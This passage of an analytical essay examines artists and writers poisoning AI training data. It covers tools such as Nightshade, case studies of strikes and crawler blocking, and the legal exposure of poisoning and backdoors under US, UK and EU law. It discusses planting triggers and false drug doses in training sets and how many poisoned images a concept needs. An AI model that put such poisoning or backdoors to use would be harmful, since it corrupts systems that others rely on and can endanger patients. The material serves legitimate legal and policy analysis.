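If the cost is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group has to reach a threshold success level of 0.2 before it makes sense for anyone else to join. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the threshold is 1, which no group can exceed, so nobody acting only for personal gain ever joins. Until a group passes its threshold, it has to subsidise its early members or rely on their convictions, but after that it can grow by itself.

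If a poisoning campaign makes a company stop scraping all artists, those who never poisoned a picture benefit as much as those who spent hours on every one, so artists have less reason to take part. Licence fees paid only to members would give them more reason, as personal protection already does. But an artist like Zakuga has a reason to use Glaze whatever other people do, so millions of downloads are weak evidence of how many artists would keep up a joint campaign. "Collective action is really hard," Alkhatib told MIT Technology Review, partly because people who use a service only briefly may not see themselves as members of a lasting community.

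### When other work will do

In the bargaining model, V is the value a picture adds to everything else the developer can use. If 10,000 illustrators draw similar dragons, removing one illustrator's work barely harms the AI model, so V is close to zero for each, even if the pictures are very valuable together. The developer would pay close to nothing for any one illustrator's work, however strong the poison, as long as it could find and drop the poisoned pictures.

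*Market Design for AI* describes the same problem from the seller's side. When a creator sells work to an AI company, the company has less need to buy from similar creators, because it can learn much of the same thing from either. If half of the dragon illustrators sign a cheap licence, the other half have much less bargaining power. A joint venture helps only if it includes most of the creators whose work could substitute for its members' work.

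Originality doesn't necessarily solve this. The model in that paper predicts an "originality penalty", in which a company that wants representative data falls further short of the socially best reward for unusual creators than for those who follow common trends. An artist whose name people type into prompts may be an exception, since customers want that particular style. Otherwise, creators probably have the best prospects in specialised fields where a few people produce most of the good material, such as technical illustration or detailed writing about an uncommon disease. Creators in these fields have the strongest case for a strike, but their case for poisoning is the weakest because false material could do the most harm there.

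## Checking what has changed AI companies' conduct

In theory, poisoning training data can raise the price of a licence, but only under narrow conditions. Creators have spent several years protesting, striking, suing and blocking crawlers, so there are real cases to compare with the theory. The questions for each case are what people withheld or spoiled, what they demanded, what the other side conceded, and what else could explain the concession.

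Many of these cases were disputes with a platform rather than an AI company. Platforms store much of the work that models learn from, so artists and programmers often have to persuade a platform before they can put pressure on a developer.

### Two strikes by moderators

In April 2023 Reddit announced charges for heavy use of its API, the interface through which other software reads the site. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) notes that Reddit wanted to stop other companies from using its data to train AI. But the price, 24 cents per 1,000 requests, also applied to independent apps that many of Reddit's volunteer moderators relied on. The developer of one such app, Apollo, expected to owe about $20 million a year (Grantham-Philips, 2023, *Despite widespread user protest, Reddit CEO says company is 'not negotiating'*).

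In June, moderators closed nearly 9,000 of Reddit's more than 100,000 active forums. They were asking Reddit to lower its charges so that the apps could survive, not to keep posts away from AI companies. Reddit exempted moderation tools and some non-commercial accessibility apps, but a moderator quoted by Fortune (2023) said it had made these concessions before the blackout started. The threat of a blackout may have helped to win them, but the blackout itself apparently led to no further concessions.

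Reddit threatened to remove moderators who refused to reopen their forums, and it took over at least one popular forum. When the last large forums gave up their protest, 1,843 of 8,829 forums were still closed, most of them small, and Gizmodo Australia declared that Reddit had won. The blackout did inconvenience one AI developer, Google, where an executive said in a private meeting that it had made search results worse. But the moderators had no demands that Google could have met.

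Moderators and contributors at Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, went on strike in the same month. According to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), they objected to new rules on moderating AI-generated content and to restrictions on the API and on data dumps, which are downloadable copies of the sites' posts. This time the company negotiated with the strikers' representatives and agreed to let moderators remove AI-generated posts, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). DevClass reported that the company also promised to keep the data dumps, though it might charge companies that build language models.

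The Stack Exchange strikers had representatives who could make a deal, and their main demand probably cost the company little. Reddit's moderators were asking the company to give up revenue shortly before it hoped to go public. The Stack Exchange strike is good evidence that organised volunteers can change a platform's policy. It is weak evidence about the effects of depriving a model of data, because the strikers withheld their work but left their old posts online. They even wanted the data dumps to stay open, which makes training easier.

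### Deleting answers on Stack Overflow

In 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to give OpenAI access to its posts, which OpenAI put at more than 59 million questions and answers. Some users tried to delete or overwrite their contributions in protest. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* describes one who replaced his most popular answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. The protesters objected that nobody had asked for their consent, and some wanted ChatGPT to name the sources of its answers. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* notes that under the site's terms, users can't revoke permission to use what they have posted. Neither article reports any concession to the protesters.

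Of all these cases, this one is the closest to creators spoiling their own work on someone else's platform. It failed because the platform had the originals and could restore them. If it had succeeded, programmers looking for help would have lost the answers immediately, while OpenAI might already have had copies.

Many more people withdraw without making any demand. *Good Question!* (2026) cites research showing that activity on Stack Overflow declined sharply after ChatGPT's release. On Unsplash, a photo-sharing site, contributors uploaded less and left more often after their pictures went into an AI training dataset. In a survey of 203 visual artists reported by UC San Diego, 60% had cut back on what they share online. Developers lose some data this way but have nobody to negotiate with. *Good Question!* argues that the leverage "runs in the other direction", because contributors leave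 and the sites' remaining users are worse off.

### ArtStation and Cara

In December 2022, artists filled the front page of ArtStation, a large portfolio site, with anti-AI images. Stanton's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* reports that the company offered a tag forbidding AI training but left it off by default, and that some users deleted their accounts. The artist behind the protest's "No AI" logo wanted the tag switched on for everyone, according to PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs*.

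In September 2026, ArtStation applied the tag to all new and existing projects and started working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers. ArtStation also says it will not sell or license artists' work to AI companies, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. It still allows AI-generated art.

The artists got much of what they wanted, but it took almost four years and a change of owner. Epic Games, which owned the site during the protest, sold it to the 3D-art company KitBash in August 2026. Plunkett (2026) reports in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that the new policy was the first thing the new management did. KitBash said it had listened to artists, and the old protest presumably made their wishes clear. KitBash also had a commercial reason to win artists back, since competitors had appeared. Plunkett found that artists' reactions mostly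 fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", the latter because companies had probably been scraping the site for years.

One competitor, Cara, bans AI-generated images from portfolios and lets artists apply Glaze when they upload. In 2024 it grew from 100,000 to 700,000 users in five days. My Modern Met's *Cara, the Anti-AI Social Media Platform for Artists* links this growth to Meta's announcement that it would train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta let users in the UK and the EU opt out because of privacy laws there, but didn't give Americans that option. Artists in all these places could threaten to leave for Cara, so privacy law explains the opt-out much better than artists leaving does.

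### Blocking crawlers and charging them

Unlike a protest, a technical block can work without a response from the AI company. In 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless a website's owner gave permission or received payment. In July 2026, 404 Media reported that owners could now set separate rules for search, agent and training crawlers. Patreon, a site where fans pay creators, uses Cloudflare to block known training crawlers while admitting crawlers that help people find its creators. An illustrator on Patreon gets this protection without editing any file or disappearing from search results.

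Robots.txt restrictions grew rapidly between 2023 and 2024, but that doesn't show that AI companies complied with them. Hutiri and colleagues cite a study that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset for training models on pictures and text. A network-level block is harder to ignore. Perplexity's use of undeclared crawlers suggests that such a block can make scraping harder, though it also shows that a determined company may get through.

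Website owners can also ask AI companies to pay. In 2025 Cloudflare launched pay-per-crawl, which lets a site quote a crawler a price before serving a page. That September, Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and others backed Really Simple Licensing, a common standard for stating prices and terms, modelled on the organisations that collect royalties for musicians. When Columbia Journalism Review reported on the standard, no major AI company had committed to honouring it. Site owners earn nothing from a posted price if the crawler can take the page anyway or its operator is willing to go without it.

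### Who gets paid for data

Reddit has had more success selling its data than its moderators had with their strike. In January 2024, six months after the API charges took effect, Reddit signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years, according to a company filing quoted by 9to5Mac. It could threaten to cut off bulk access to its whole archive. But Google was also buying a structured feed of new posts, which it could display in its products as well as use for training, so the price doesn't show how much it would have paid just for permission to train.

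Even a company of Reddit's size can't count on selling AI companies a licence to its data. In July 2026 International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered reports that Reddit would not extend Google's licence. A week later Reddit published its quarterly results without announcing any new licence, and its shares fell 21% in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Its revenue had risen 61%, mostly from advertising. Reddit's executives also want chatbots to cite the site and send people to it, so money may not be the only obstacle. It is unclear whether Reddit was holding out for better terms or the buyers had lost interest.

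AI companies make these deals with platforms, not with the people who wrote the posts. Stack Overflow locked some contributors out of their accounts for trying to withdraw posts the company was selling. A platform can sell or block access to a whole collection, while each contributor controls only a few posts and often can't take them back.

A platform can also bargain for its contributors. CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, stopped allowing AI training under its standard listings in May 2026. According to CGTrader's *Can my models still be licensed for AI training*, a buyer who wants to train on the models now needs an agreement that CGTrader negotiates for the sellers, who can still refuse. This resembles the joint ventures economists have proposed, although a marketplace has its own interests and may not push for the price its sellers want.

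### Contracts and settlements

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for about five months in 2023. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, won a three-year contract under which AI-generated scripts do not count as "literary material", so writers do not have to share credit with software (Fortune, 2023). The strike was also about pay, so it is hard to say how much the studios gave up for the AI terms in particular. The studios needed new scripts, and the union could promise that its members would return to work. Freelance illustrators have neither advantage with AI developers. The contract also binds the writers' employers, and its rule about credit doesn't stop an AI company from training on old scripts.

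Book authors obtained far more money by going to court. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That is more than seven times the value of the licences Reddit signed in January 2024. The authors brought a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, without withholding or poisoning anything. Nobody had to recruit hundreds of thousands of writers or stop them from free-riding. Because US copyright law sets damages for each work, losing at trial could have cost Anthropic much more.

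The claims concerned how the company had obtained the books, not whether training on them was lawful. Other developers now have a strong reason not to use pirated copies, but they could buy the books instead without asking the authors for permission to train on them.

### Looking for an effect of Nightshade

Zhao told Communications of the ACM that he hopes Nightshade will make it too risky for companies to train on unlicensed pictures. If this were working, a developer might say it had changed its suppliers or filters because of poisoned images, or a licence might guarantee originals free of poison.

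None of the cases above includes anything of the kind, and the dates rule out poisoning as a cause in some of them. ArtStation introduced its opt-out tag before Glaze or Nightshade existed. Reddit, which is largely text, signed its first large licences in the same month that Nightshade came out. ArtStation's new policy in 2026 came late enough for poisoning to have played a part, but the measures 80 Level lists are tags, blocking and new terms of service, with no mention of cloaking or poisoning.

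Even if Nightshade makes new web pictures more expensive to use, developers have alternatives to paying illustrators. *Pick Your Poison*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, suggests that they could use established datasets or frames from videos. They could also clean the pictures with a tool like LightShed.

The tools may also weaken a data strike. According to *Pick Your Poison*, the artists Kelly McKernan and Autumn Beverly cited Glaze and Nightshade as reasons for putting their work back online. A developer that can remove the tools' changes from the images can then train on work that a strike would have withheld.

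Poisoning may have affected developers in ways that outsiders cannot see. AI companies keep their filters secret, and the full text of a licence is rarely public. A company that had started buying pictures because of Nightshade would have good reason not to say so, since an admission would encourage more poisoning. Internal documents released in a lawsuit could settle the question. Artists who won a deal through a public campaign would presumably want to announce it, so the absence of public campaigns from these cases is slightly stronger evidence that they had no effect than the absence of poisoning is.

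### What the cases support

| Case | What people withheld or spoiled | Main demand | Concession | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit blackout, 2023 | Access to nearly 9,000 forums | Lower API charges | Exemptions for some tools, before the blackout | Reddit needed its moderators' tools |
| Stack Exchange strike, 2023 | Volunteers' work | Removal of AI answers, open data | Largely granted | Low cost to the company |
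| Stack Overflow edits, 2024 | Popular answers | Consent or credit | None reported | |
| ArtStation protest, from 2022 | Front page, some accounts | Opt-out by default | Granted in 2026 | New owner, competition |
| Reddit's licences, 2024 | Bulk access to posts | Payment | $203 million | Value of a live feed |
| Screenwriters' strike, 2023 | New scripts | Pay and limits on AI | Three-year contract | AI was only one issue |
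| Lawsuit over pirated books | Nothing | Damages | $1.5 billion | |

Strikes have worked when the strikers were hard to replace and someone could negotiate for them. In the two clear successes, people withheld work and a platform or an employer made the concession. In none of these cases did an AI company change its conduct because individual creators withheld existing data. This is weak evidence that a large, organised data strike by creators would fail, because nobody in these cases attempted one.

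The evidence for blocking is stronger, mainly as a tool for platforms and large publishers. It can keep out at least some crawlers, and controlling access helped Reddit sell licences. Individual creators can benefit when their platform blocks crawlers, but they aren't guaranteed a share of the licensing revenue.

The argument that poisoning gives artists bargaining power still rests on theory and on the hopes of the tools' developers. A legislator who wants to allow poisoning because it will bring artists licence fees has no example to cite. Artists' interest in protecting their own pictures is a separate reason to allow it, and doesn't depend on any company agreeing to pay.

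## Applying computer-crime and civil law to poisoning

No court is known to have ruled on whether a creator who poisons training data breaks the law. The closest statutes are hacking laws written before image generators existed. If these laws already cover Nightshade, lawmakers would need to add an exemption to allow it. Otherwise, they would need to create a new offence to ban it.

### The US offence

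The main hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Most of its offences require someone to access a computer without permission, and an illustrator who posts a picture does not access the developer's computers. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) has no such requirement. The text in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer. In practice, a protected computer is any computer connected to the internet, including many outside the US.

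Transmission is probably the easiest element to prove, because a website's owner sets up the server to send a page whenever a crawler requests it. Pictures and text count as "information", so a prosecutor doesn't have to argue that a poisoned picture is a kind of code. An illustrator who posts on someone else's platform is less directly involved in the transmission, because the platform's server sends the file.

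The harder question is damage, which the statute defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied this definition to a paid service that learns from its users' feedback. Their example of such learning was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to post racist remarks within 24 hours. They concluded that poisoning such a system is a prima facie violation, meaning one that stands unless the defendant can answer it. They thought tricking a finished model with a doctored input probably isn't a violation, because the system stays intact.

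Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues had been more cautious two years earlier in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018). They thought the statute could plausibly cover an attack on a healthcare dataset that changed the drug doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%, but they could not say at what point a system that learns from the public counts as damaged.

A creator might also argue that a model trained from scratch was never in a better condition, so poison can't have impaired it. A prosecutor could reply that the dataset was sound before the poisoned files went in, though both arguments are untested. The prosecutor's case would be stronger if the company was further training an existing model, because the model's performance could be compared before and after.

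One illustrator may do no measurable damage, because poisoning even the concept "dragon" would take roughly 12,500 poisoned pictures in a large dataset. The lack of damage isn't a complete defence, because the statute also punishes attempts.

The damage has to be intentional, and recklessness isn't enough. An artist who uses Glaze can say she only wanted her own pictures to be useless to imitators. Someone who uses Nightshade will find this harder to say, since the program is meant to corrupt what a model learns about a concept. Poison Fountain's makers have said publicly that they want to inflict damage, which would make their intent much easier to prove.

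The last element, lack of authorisation, applies to the damage, not to access to the computer. The best-known recent decision, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), therefore settles little here. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the Supreme Court limited "exceeding authorized access" to obtaining information that is off limits to the person. Before that ruling, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that a poisoner who broke a service's terms might also commit an access offence in some parts of the United States. That risk is now much smaller, but the damage offence remains.

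A first offender faces up to ten years in prison if the damage causes at least $5,000 in losses in a year, affects someone's medical treatment, threatens public health or reaches ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. The maximum rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, so a person who plants false drug doses in training data risks a far longer sentence than one who makes an image model confuse dogs with cats.

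### The UK offence

Under section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by doing an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, if they intend certain harms or are reckless about causing them. These harms include impairing the operation of a program or "the reliability of any such data", and the second of these fits the poisoning of a training set fairly well.

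This offence is wider than the American one. Recklessness is enough, so a Nightshade user who knows that a university might train on the pictures can't defend themselves simply by saying that their target was a large company. The offence also doesn't require actual harm. Someone who intends to impair a model can be guilty even if a filter removes every poisoned file. The maximum sentence is ten years. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that create a significant risk of serious damage, with a maximum of 14 years for risks such as disruption of food or energy supplies, and life if the risk is of death, illness or injury, or of serious damage to national security.

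Section 3 covers only unauthorised acts. An act is unauthorised if the person doing it isn't responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is. An illustrator is responsible for her own website but not for Stability AI's computers, so whether her act is unauthorised depends on which of the two it relates to. To be guilty, she must also have known that she lacked authority, and she may not have known this if she sincerely believed she could publish what she liked on her own site.

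In the UK, section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a section 3 offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. If using Nightshade were a section 3 offence, its makers might also be committing an offence by distributing it.

### The EU directive and German law

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets minimum rules for member states' criminal law. *Article 4 Illegal system interference* requires them to punish people who seriously hinder or interrupt an information system by inputting, altering or otherwise interfering with data. *Article 5 Illegal data interference* covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data, but not inputting it. Both offences require intent and leave out minor cases.

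Article 5 is a poor fit because poison adds new files and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Article 4 does cover inputting data, but a model that draws a cat when asked for a dog still runs, and a court might not consider that serious hindrance. A trap that ties up a crawler for days comes closer to serious hindrance.

The person must also act "without right", which the directive defines as without authorisation from the system's owner or another right holder, or in a way national law doesn't permit. Unlike UK law, the directive makes supplying tools a crime only if the supplier directly intends people to commit an offence with them. Denmark, where one of ShieldFont's two makers is based, isn't bound by the directive and applies its own law.

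Germany's offence of computer sabotage goes further than Article 5. The Council of Europe's English version includes "entering or transmitting data" with the intention of causing damage to another. The German text, in Hochschule Mittweida's *§ 303b Computersabotage*, uses the broader word *Nachteil*, which means any disadvantage. But the offender must seriously disrupt data processing that is of substantial importance to someone else. The maximum sentence is three years, or five if the processing is of substantial importance to a business or public authority, and an attempt is also an offence. Training a commercial model would presumably be important enough, but it is doubtful that a few thousand poisoned pictures would seriously disrupt it.

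### When the crawler fetches the poison

The main hacking precedents don't cover creators who poison their own pages, because the developer's crawler downloads the poisoned material. In an ordinary attack, the attacker sends something to the victim's computer.

A creator can argue that publishing on their own site is an act on their own computer, which needs nobody else's permission. The developer's staff sent the crawler, stored what it found, kept it after filtering and chose to train on it. If a page became an unauthorised act on someone else's computer whenever a crawler copied it, every novelist or satirist whose page was crawled would commit such an act, and would escape punishment only because they meant no harm. The argument is stronger if the site's robots.txt file disallowed crawling.

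The argument against the creator is that the company agreed to receive a picture but not the damage hidden in it. Someone who hides a virus on a web page also waits for visitors to fetch it, and few people would blame the visitors. How the harmful data travels does not matter much either, because Siva Kumar and colleagues note that US courts have accepted that a transmission can happen on a USB stick.

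A poisoned picture is only partly like a virus, because a virus runs commands its victim never chose, while the picture does nothing until a company deliberately trains on it.

The nearest precedent is the High Court of Justice's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon, who was 16 and had lost his job at an insurance company, used a mail-bombing program to flood the company's servers. His lawyer argued that anyone who sets up a server to receive emails consents to receiving them. The judges disagreed, saying that the owner gives implied consent to ordinary messages but not to ones sent to disrupt the system, just as a householder with a letter box doesn't consent to someone choking it with rubbish. They suggested asking what the company would have said if Lennon had asked permission first.

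If a court put that question to an artist who uses Nightshade, she would lose, because no developer would agree to receive poisoned pictures. But Lennon sent his emails to the company's servers, whereas the artist sent the developer nothing and may even have asked it not to collect her work. One of the judges also distinguished emails that the recipient merely doesn't want from a flood that overwhelms the server. The case was about an older version of section 3, which required an unauthorised modification of a computer's contents. The court found only that Lennon had a case to answer, and the prosecution still had to prove that he knew the emails were unauthorised.

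The creator probably has the better argument in the UK, at least for pictures that people come to look at. The argument is weaker in the US, because the statute concerns unauthorised damage and the developer plainly didn't authorise any. It is also weaker everywhere for someone who uses Poison Fountain, since those pages have no readers and exist only to reach a model.

A developer that ignored an opt-out hasn't necessarily committed a crime. According to Ropes & Gray, a federal appeals court found in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that scraping public profiles probably didn't breach the hacking statute. It is a separate question whether the developer's conduct could still justify self-help, which means protecting one's own interest without going to court.

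### Threats, deals and group campaigns

Creators who use poisoning as a bargaining tool may face other charges. Section 1030(a)(7) makes it a crime to threaten to damage a protected computer with intent to extort money or something else of value. It also covers demanding money over damage that the person caused in order to make the demand. The maximum sentence for a first offence is five years in prison.

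An association that asks for a licence fee for its members' pictures is doing ordinary business. But if it has scattered poisoned pictures through a public dataset and asks $400,000 for a list of them, as in the bargaining example, its demand comes close to the wording of the statute. Vincent and colleagues' idea of offering an "antidote" in return for concessions has the same problem. The association would reply that payment for its own work isn't extortion. This is convincing for the part of the price that reflects the pictures' value, but much less so for the part that comes from damage to other people's data.

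Conspiracy is also an offence, so each member of a poisoning campaign faces more legal risk the better organised it is. Poisoning common concepts requires many artists to agree on the same false target, and a written plan would give a prosecutor evidence of both the agreement and the intent.

### Claims by developers

A company can itself sue under the US hacking statute if a violation has cost it at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the damage and restoring the system. It has two years to sue. If the claim is based only on financial loss, the company can recover only economic damages. A developer that spent $400,000 searching a dataset for poison would easily pass the threshold, but would still have to prove every element of the offence, including intent.

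Trespass to chattels is an older claim for interference with someone's movable property. According to Ropes & Gray, it applies when someone accesses a computer system without authorisation and damages it or impairs how it works. Courts have applied it to scrapers. A developer would have a weak claim against a creator who poisoned data, because the creator didn't access the developer's system. A website's owner might have a much stronger claim against a scraper. If sued over Nepenthes, Aaron B. could respond with a claim over the load from Facebook's crawler. No court has tested either claim.

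To prove misrepresentation, a company would generally have to show that the creator made a false statement intending the company to rely on it, that the company reasonably did so, and that it lost money as a result. ShieldFont puts false statements in a page's source code, but no employee reads the page before the crawler stores it, and a company that took the text despite an express objection can hardly claim to have trusted the author. An illustrator who promised in a contract to supply clean originals but delivered Nightshade files, however, would have almost no defence. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, recommends that companies demand warranties of data integrity from their AI suppliers.

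### Claims by injured users

A patient harmed by a chatbot's answer would have to sue the creator in negligence, and generally prove that the creator owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury. Someone who knowingly publishes a wrong drug dose so that a model will repeat it can foresee an injury. But it is much less clear that an anonymous writer owes a duty to every future user of an unknown product.

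Causation would be even harder to prove. The company's decisions to collect the page, train on it and sell the product all come between the writer and the patient, and the patient would normally need the company's records to show that the model was trained on the page. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2018 that machine-learning products combine parts from so many suppliers that it is hard to tell which one failed. They also found no settled standard of careful development that a court could apply to a company. The patient would still probably sue the company first, since it is easier to find and has more money. Penningtons Manches Cooper warns organisations of a negligence risk if they don't keep their training data clean.

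The negligence claim over poisoning that looks strongest doesn't involve a model. If a blind reader's screen reader spoke ShieldFont's altered version of a dosage, the reader would have a much shorter chain of causation to prove than in a claim that involves one. The writer would also be the obvious defendant, with no AI company in between.

### Platform terms

Terms of use bind creators more firmly than crawlers, because a creator usually clicked to accept them when opening an account and a crawler did not. Ropes & Gray distinguishes clickwrap agreements, which a user accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box, from browsewrap terms, which supposedly bind people just because they use the site. US courts generally enforce clickwrap but are reluctant to enforce browsewrap unless the user knew of the terms or had clear notice of them.

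If a platform's terms prohibit disruptive or misleading uploads, it can delete poisoned files and close the account without going to court. Stack Overflow did much the same to users who overwrote their answers. An AI company usually can't enforce those terms because it isn't a party to them. Platforms can also try to use their terms against AI companies. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had breached Reddit's user agreement by training on Reddit data and had committed trespass to chattels.

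Breaking a platform's terms is rarely a crime by itself. The European Union's directive rules out criminal liability for access that is unauthorised only because it breaches terms of service, and *Van Buren* supports a similar limit in the US. Platforms that want to allow cloaking and forbid backdoors can write that into their terms without new legislation.

### The seven cases

The table applies these rules to the seven test cases. "Exposure" means the risk of losing a case if someone brings one. Apart from the first case and breaches of platform terms, the entries are predictions about untested law.

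| Case | Likely exposure | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deleting a portfolio | None under these laws | No false or altered data reaches anyone |
| 2. Cloaking pictures | Low | Intent: whether spoiling an imitator's fine-tuning counts as intended damage |
| 3. Poisoning one's own pictures | Low to moderate | Authorisation: whether posting them is an act on the developer's computer; also whether a wrong concept is damage |
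| 4. Crawler trap | Low | Damage: whether it seriously hinders a crawler that could leave |
| 5. False code or facts on one's own site | Moderate, higher for dangerous subjects | Intent; for injured people, duty of care and causation |
| 6. False material in a shared repository or encyclopedia | High | Consent: whether permission to contribute covers sabotage |
| 7. Backdoor | High | Intent and damage, both easier to prove than in the other cases |

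Legal exposure rises sharply in case 6 because the poisoner puts false material directly on someone else's server, which removes the difficulty about crawlers. An encyclopedia that anyone may edit is like the open mail server in *Lennon*. Its operator implicitly consents to honest contributions but not to sabotage. People who use Slopinator to upload faulty code to public repositories face this greater exposure, even if posting the same code on their own sites would have been fairly safe.

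Someone who plants a backdoor only on their own pages can still argue that the crawler fetched the material. But hundreds of documents with the same trigger and response leave little doubt about the purpose, and a developer can demonstrate the effect by typing the trigger into the model. Poison Fountain's scattered errors are much harder to link to any particular failure.

### AI companies' duty to defend themselves

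The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply AI systems. Schoettner (2026), in *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, quotes Article 15(5), which covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate the training data, and the article names data poisoning. Ordinary image generators usually aren't high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, have a broader duty to give the model adequate cybersecurity protection, but that duty doesn't mention poisoning by name.

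Neither duty makes the poisoner liable. The Act regulates providers and creates no offence for someone who publishes a misleading picture. A prosecutor might point out that Article 15(5) treats poisoning as an attack, but the article doesn't define when publishing on one's own site counts as an attack. The prosecutor would also still need an offence under national law.

A provider's failure to filter its data does not excuse the poisoner either, just as an open door does not excuse a burglar. But a hospital that bought a poisoned diagnostic system could cite that failure against the supplier, and the supplier might recover less from the poisoner if it had ignored an obvious risk. The 2013 directive encourages member states to make organisations liable when they have clearly not protected their systems adequately.

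### Cases, bills and guidance by late 2026

No creator is known to have been prosecuted for protective poisoning, or sued for it by an AI company, in the US, the UK, the EU or China. China's offence of damaging computer systems, in Article 286 of its Criminal Law, may fit poisoning better than the EU's Article 5 because it covers adding data as well as deleting or altering it, but the offence requires serious consequences.

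There is also no known bill in the US Congress or a state legislature aimed at creators who poison their own work. This finding is weaker, because hundreds of AI bills are in circulation and one of them could easily contain a clause on poisoning. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. But the tracker covers only selected topics.

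The lack of cases doesn't prove that poisoning is lawful. A developer that sued an illustrator would have to show that it had copied her pictures, which it would be very reluctant to do while fighting copyright claims. It would also have to trace damage to her, and she probably couldn't pay for it. Prosecutors have had no identified victim to act for.

There is little official guidance either. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cites a 2022 US Justice Department policy that directs prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers. That policy would help someone who tests poison to find weaknesses, but not someone who spreads it to cause damage. The Australian Federal Police are developing a poisoning tool. Their article *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a program meant to stop criminals from using people's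 pictures to make child abuse material and deepfakes. At least one government therefore doesn't regard the technique as wrong in itself, though a police project is weak evidence of what private citizens may do.

Legal commentators disagree. Monash University scholars, in *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (Stuff, 2026), call individual users' position "less clear" than developers' and warn that US or UK computer-misuse penalties may apply. The US law firm Gordon Feinblatt, in *Deterring AI Training on Your Works*, suggests that website owners consider "adding fake content or watermarks to trap infringers" and mentions no legal risk. Bick (2024) describes poisoning as a "novel legal self-help technique". Creators who follow the more relaxed advice rely on a defence that no court has yet accepted.

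## When the law lets people protect their own interests

People with a grievance normally have to take it to court, but the law leaves some room for self-help. A landowner may put up a fence. In the United States, a lender may tow away a car whose buyer has stopped paying, as long as nobody breaches the peace. A creator accused of sabotage could argue that poisoning a picture is self-help too, and Bick already calls it that. Whether the argument works depends on what the poison does, whom it hurts, and whether training on the picture violated any right.

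### Spring guns and poisoned lunches

The best-known American case on traps is *Katko v. Briney*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in 1971. Thieves had been breaking into Edward and Bertha Briney's empty farmhouse for years. The Brineys boarded up windows and put up "no trespassing" signs, and finally fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from it to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door and the gun shot him in the leg. Although Katko was a thief, the court upheld an award of $30,000 against the Brineys. It said that the law values human safety above property, and that owners can't use a device to do what they couldn't lawfully do in person.

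The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, allows milder devices, such as barbed wire, that are unlikely to cause serious injury. The owner must use them reasonably, and the device must either be customary or come with a warning to likely intruders.

Hidden traps also hurt people they were not meant for. In *Bird v Holbrook*, an English case from 1828, a man set a spring gun in his walled tulip garden and gave no warning. It injured a youth who had climbed in to fetch a neighbour's peahen, and the court held the owner liable. A student who downloads a public dataset containing poisoned pictures is in a similar position to the youth.

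Someone whose lunch keeps disappearing from an office fridge may lock the box. If he likes very hot food, he may also pack that, even if the thief will suffer. But if he adds a laxative to make the thief ill, he has probably committed an offence, even though the lunch is his. Fordham IPLJ's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* similarly distinguishes Glaze, which it treats as defence, from Nightshade, which it calls "more aggressive".

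### Where the comparison with injury fails

The rule in *Katko* is strict because the law values human safety above property. When poisoned training data makes a model draw a cat instead of a dog, both sides mostly have money at stake, so a court has less reason to forbid poisoning outright. It would more likely ask whether the damage was proportionate to the interest the creator was protecting. This is an inference, since no court is known to have applied *Katko* to training data. A developer can also limit the harm in ways Katko could not, by inspecting the pictures, testing the model or going back to an earlier version.

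In one respect, though, poison is worse than the gun. The gun could hurt only the person who opened the door, while a poisoned model can harm people who took nothing. If the poison consists of false drug doses, that harm could be bodily, and the writer who planted them could hardly argue that only software was at risk.

### Trap entries and decoy songs

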